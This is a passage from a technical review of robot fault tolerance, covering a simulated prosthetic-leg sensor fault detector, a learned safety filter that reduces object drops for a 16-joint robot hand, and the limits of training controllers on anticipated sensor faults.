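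The system was tested only in simulation, on a leg with four muscles and 40 sensors. One network predicts each sensor's reading from the commands sent to the muscles, along with a standard deviation. If the actual reading is more than three standard deviations from the prediction, the software sets it to zero. A second network, trained with up to 90% of the readings set to zero, estimates the knee angle from the remaining readings.

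The researchers then damaged 30% of the sensors in four ways. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the knee angle:

| Fault | With the detector | Without the detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6° | 4.3° |
| Readings of zero | 6.4° | 5.1° |
| Sensor stretched out of place | 7.5° | 10.9° |
| Constant upward offset | 7.0° | 22.3° |
| Random deviations | 6.7° | 11.7° |

Fault training was enough to handle readings of zero, the fault it had included. The detector made a large difference for other faults because it turned them into readings of zero. When every sensor worked, the detector added about 1.3 degrees of error because it sometimes rejected healthy readings.

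The detector assumes that the muscle commands alone determine how the leg moves. When Sugiyama and colleagues held the simulated foot still, the readings no longer matched the predictions and the software rejected every sensor. A prosthetic leg meets a similar outside force whenever the foot lands. The researchers tried a rule that keeps all the readings if more than half look faulty for five samples in a row. This kept the estimate accurate, but it would also ignore a real fault that affected most of the sensors, such as a failing power supply.

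The simulation also left out drift. Because preset muscle commands moved the leg, the tests don't show what happens when a controller acts on the estimated angle.

### A learned filter that prevents drops

The safety layer itself can also be learned. In October 2026, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, described a filter for a 16-joint robot hand that moves objects such as a knife or a wineglass into requested positions. The filter adds a correction to each command from the hand's learned controller. For every time step in which the hand keeps hold of the object, the filter earns a training reward of

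1 / (1 + *w* × mean squared correction),

and a drop ends the rewards. If *w* is 0.5 and the filter changes every joint's command by 0.5, the reward for that step falls from 1 to 0.89. That is a small loss if the correction prevents a drop. The operator can change *w* after training, and a lower value lets the filter intervene more.

The researchers tested the filter on a real hand, with 1,200 requested positions for each version:

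| Source of the object's position | Drops, no filter | Drops, with filter | Positions reached, no filter | Positions reached, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion-capture system | 16 | 4 | 95.2% | 91.5% |
| Depth camera on the wrist | 88 | 46 | 71.8% | 66.7% |

With the depth camera, the filter helped much less with the wineglass, reducing drops only from 51 to 40. Chuang and colleagues suspect that differences between simulated and real depth images are the cause. The filter and the controller use the same camera, so a bad image can cause errors in both, which is a common-cause failure.

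The filter was also less useful on tasks far from its training. The hand picked up a rubber duck and stood it upright in seven of ten trials without the filter, but in only three of ten with it.

In simulation, the researchers compared their filter, which makes gradual corrections, with one that resembles a Simplex design. In the Simplex-like filter, a learned monitor predicts a drop and then switches to a learned fallback. With the rubber duck, the Simplex-like filter reached 79.3% of positions and dropped the duck in 8.2% of attempts, while the gradual filter reached 91.3% and dropped it in 4.5%. Many drops followed a barely visible change in finger movement, which may have made them hard for a monitor to predict. Because both filters were learned, the comparison does not show that a learned filter is better than a rule-based one.

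A learned filter is a poor replacement for a rule that engineers can write down. The clamp on the prosthetic ankle enforces its limit whatever the network outputs, but this filter has no such guarantee and lacks the proofs available for some model-based filters. Chuang and colleagues also kept fixed limits, using ordinary code to restrict how fast each joint's target can move after the filter's correction, and they found this restriction essential. The learned filter is more useful for dangers that are hard to express as a limit, such as a slipping object, and it should work inside the fixed rules.

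### When fault training reduces the need for a fallback

Fault training is most useful for faults that engineers can anticipate and that leave enough information in the other sensors. It suits a loose cable on one of several motion sensors much better than the failure of a leg's only load cell, because the remaining sensors may not provide enough information to estimate the load. If a device can safely switch off, like the ankle exoskeleton that Tourk and colleagues tested, a fallback is usually better.

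Even good fault training mostly reduces how often the fallback acts. If a controller can handle nine in ten sensor faults, the user has a tenth as many handovers to the fallback, but the remaining faults still require one. Fault training can also hide a dead sensor until a second one fails, so the supervisor should report a fault even when the controller can work through it.

Controllers sometimes work well despite faults that were not in their training. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) describes a walking robot that did no worse when its depth data had more gaps than in training, and sometimes did slightly better because it moved more cautiously. With one front camera off, it still crossed most terrain but struggled with high obstacles. *Deep Learning for Motion Classification in Ankle Exoskeletons* (2024) reports that a classifier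 still worked well when sensors were set to zero, though it had not been trained on that fault. Its designers chose zeros as an example because they considered it impractical to anticipate every way a sensor can fail.

These results put no bound on the next unfamiliar fault. In effect, training tries to raise an average over the faults it includes:

average success = *q*₁*s*₁ + *q*₂*s*₂ + …

Here *q* is how often each fault occurs in training and *s* is the success rate with that fault. A fault that never occurs in training has a *q* of zero, so its success rate could be anything from 0% to 100% without changing the average. More training on the same faults does not fix this. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods for missing inputs need retraining for each new pattern of loss. A controller trained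 with black images as the only fault could do almost anything when the picture freezes, unless a separate layer limits its commands.
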